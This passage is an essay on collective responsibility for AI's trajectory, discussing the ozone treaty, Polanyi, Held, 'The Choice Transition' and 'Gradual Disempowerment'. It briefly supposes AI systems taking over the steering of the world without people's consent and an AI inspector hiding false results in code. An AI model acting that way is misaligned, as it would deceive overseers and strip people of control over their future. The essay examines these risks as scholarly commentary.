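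The ozone treaty shows how a central choice and scattered knowledge can work together. Governments set a limit on CFCs and left companies to decide how to meet it. DuPont expected to sell electronics firms a new chemical for cleaning circuit boards, but many switched to water-based cleaning or changed their production so the boards needed no cleaning. Neither DuPont nor the diplomats had planned this. A limit on the pace or size of AI training could similarly leave people free to find the best uses for existing models.

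In Hayek's view, if nobody planned an outcome, nobody is responsible for it as a whole, although each person is responsible for the harm they could foresee. Somebody must also maintain the rules that make unplanned order work.

### The rules somebody chose

Karl Polanyi, an economic historian, argued in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that free markets did not arise on their own. "Laissez-faire was planned", he wrote. In England, for example, Parliament reformed poor relief in 1834 so that people who could work had little choice but to sell their labour. The state had to create a national labour market before that market could set wages.

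AI companies also depend on rules that someone chose. Company law protects their shareholders from most losses, copyright law affects what they can train on, and competition law discourages them from agreeing to slow down. Tax law influences how quickly their customers automate. Kulveit and colleagues note that human labour comes with payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules, while AI systems face few equivalent costs. Suppose a worker's salary is $50,000 and the employer pays another $10,000 in taxes and insurance. Software that does the same job for $55,000 saves money only because of those extra charges, so an employer who switches is responding to tax law as well as to the market.

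Polanyi's argument is a good answer to the claim that leaving AI to the market means leaving it alone. It shows that alternatives are open, because people made the market's rules and can change them. It doesn't show that anyone has decided about AI. The legislators who gave shareholders limited liability in the nineteenth century were not thinking about superintelligence, so they did not consider the question on behalf of the people it now affects. But experts and company employees have told today's legislators what is at stake.

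### When doing nothing counts as a decision

Not deciding is a decision only for someone who could have acted. Stone Age foragers did not decide to let farming take over the world, because no person or group could have prevented it.

Someone who could have prevented an outcome has not necessarily decided on it. A driver who falls asleep at the wheel has not decided to crash, but he is responsible if he knew he was tired and kept driving. President Trump made a decision when he rejected the call for a slower pace, but if Congress never considers a law against dangerous models, it will be more like the driver, at fault for the neglect without having decided anything.

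Humanity as a whole is harder to blame, because it has no government that could have acted. The philosopher Virginia Held considered a smaller version of this problem in 1970, when she asked whether a random collection of people could be morally responsible. She imagined strangers in a subway carriage who watch one passenger attack another. Together they could easily stop the attacker, and she argued that they are responsible as a group if they don't, because what they should do is obvious. When it isn't obvious, she thought strangers could still be responsible for failing to organise themselves to decide what to do.

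The second kind of responsibility fits AI better, since people disagree about what to do. Organising eight billion people is much harder than organising a subway carriage, and responsibility for it is uneven because some people can do much more than others. A nurse in Lagos can do almost nothing, while the American and Chinese governments and the heads of the leading companies could do a great deal. Those governments and company heads share the blame if nobody builds a way for humanity to decide, even if they are not to blame for a decision that humanity never made.

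A decision needs someone to make it and something to be decided. Anthropic decided to postpone a training run, the Commerce Department decided to block two models, and voters in Conneaut, Ohio, decided against large data centres. Nobody decided how fast AI as a whole should improve. People who say that "humanity is deciding" usually either don't specify who is making the decision or are describing what they hope will happen. Saying that "nobody is deciding" is equally misleading if it leaves out the many people whose decisions greatly affect the overall outcome.

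### Becoming able to choose

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas think humanity cannot yet choose its course but may become able to. In *The Choice Transition* they describe history as a series of forces, each of which produced the next without any plan. Physics led to life, and biological evolution led to human culture. Unlike these forces, people can look ahead. So far they are good at steering small and medium-sized projects, such as a building or a vaccination campaign, but poor at steering the world.

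According to the essay, a group that wants to steer on the largest scale must be able to foresee how new forces will emerge, care about the long-term results, and coordinate well enough to carry out its plans. A sufficiently powerful group that meets all three requirements can prevent any new force from displacing it, so the shift to deliberate steering would probably be permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas call this shift the choice transition and think it very likely to happen eventually. A world of many factions with no single ruler would also qualify if the factions could foresee disruptive changes and agree on how to avoid the ones nobody wanted.

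The ozone treaty is a small example of all three abilities. Molina and Rowland supplied the foresight, fear of skin cancer made people care, and the treaty coordinated them. But their foresight was limited. Wang (2026), in *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效*, reports for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that many of the chemicals that replaced CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, some of which trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide. In 2016 governments amended the treaty to phase those down too. Good steering seems to depend at least as much on noticing mistakes in time as on predicting everything correctly.

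That should worry anyone who hopes for a permanent transition, because nobody could correct a group that nobody could displace. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas acknowledge that the result might be very good or very bad, and that AI systems might end up doing the steering, with or without people's consent. Their view of responsibility, which is close to Held's, is that people owe the future the ability to make a correct decision more than they owe it a correct decision now.

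### Whether AI will weaken that ability

Douglas also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, which explains how the ability might disappear instead. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them on purpose, for instance by voting or going on strike, and because these systems need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always held.

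If AI does most of the work, the need for people shrinks. Wages make up about 60 per cent of the American economy, and a general strike there would stop most production within days. If that share fell to 5 per cent, the same strike might have almost no effect. A government that raised its money by taxing AI companies would also have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which are often poorly accountable to their people. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and that check might disappear if machines replaced them.

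All of this can happen without anyone planning it or any AI system rebelling, because each company automates to keep up with its competitors and each government to keep up with its rivals. Attempts to fix one problem can make another worse. If the state pays everyone an income because they have lost their jobs, people depend on the state just as it stops depending on them. People could grow richer for a long time while losing control over what happens next.

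AI might also make it harder for business owners to act on conscience. Suppose a firm spends 5 per cent of its revenue on treating animals or workers better than the law requires. It can survive if its rivals waste 10 per cent of theirs through bad management. If AI makes every rival almost perfectly efficient, the same 5 per cent could bankrupt it. *The Choice Transition* also makes this argument, and suggests that such competition might delay or prevent a deliberate choice.

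Oil states are imperfect evidence for these fears. Norway has grown rich on oil and remained a democracy, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found any. That suggests countries could keep control of AI if they protected their institutions early, and that they might struggle to build strong ones later. The paper may also underestimate how long voters keep their power. In November 2026, American towns used ordinary ballots to turn away an industry that had spent a trillion dollars. Votes would keep their legal force if wages fell, but politicians may find it easier to ignore or restrict them.

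AI could also make people much better at choosing. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas suggest that better forecasts would show people where their choices lead, and that AI assistants could negotiate on behalf of many people at once, bringing back draft agreements for them to approve. Two rivals could give their secrets to an AI that worked out a fair bargain and was then deleted. The Baruch Plan failed in 1946 partly because the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would show the Americans what to bomb. AI inspectors might solve this problem, because they could examine everything in a data centre and report only whether its owner had kept the agreement.

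Both sides would have to trust the inspector, though, which is difficult because a skilled programmer can hide a false result in innocent-looking code. They might have to build the inspector together and let each other's experts test it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* recommends some of the same tools, including AI delegates that represent people's interests and better methods of forecasting and bargaining. It also suggests taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of important decisions. The paper itself explains that such limits are hard to keep, because companies gain more by evading costlier rules and a country that adopts a rule alone may fall behind countries that don't. The limits would therefore need the kind of international agreement that the tools are supposed to make possible.

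Much depends on which uses of AI spread first. Companies will readily pay for software that saves them money. A tool that helped rival companies or countries restrain themselves would benefit nearly everyone, but few customers would buy it for that purpose. Governments may have to create a market for it, as they did for DuPont's substitutes.
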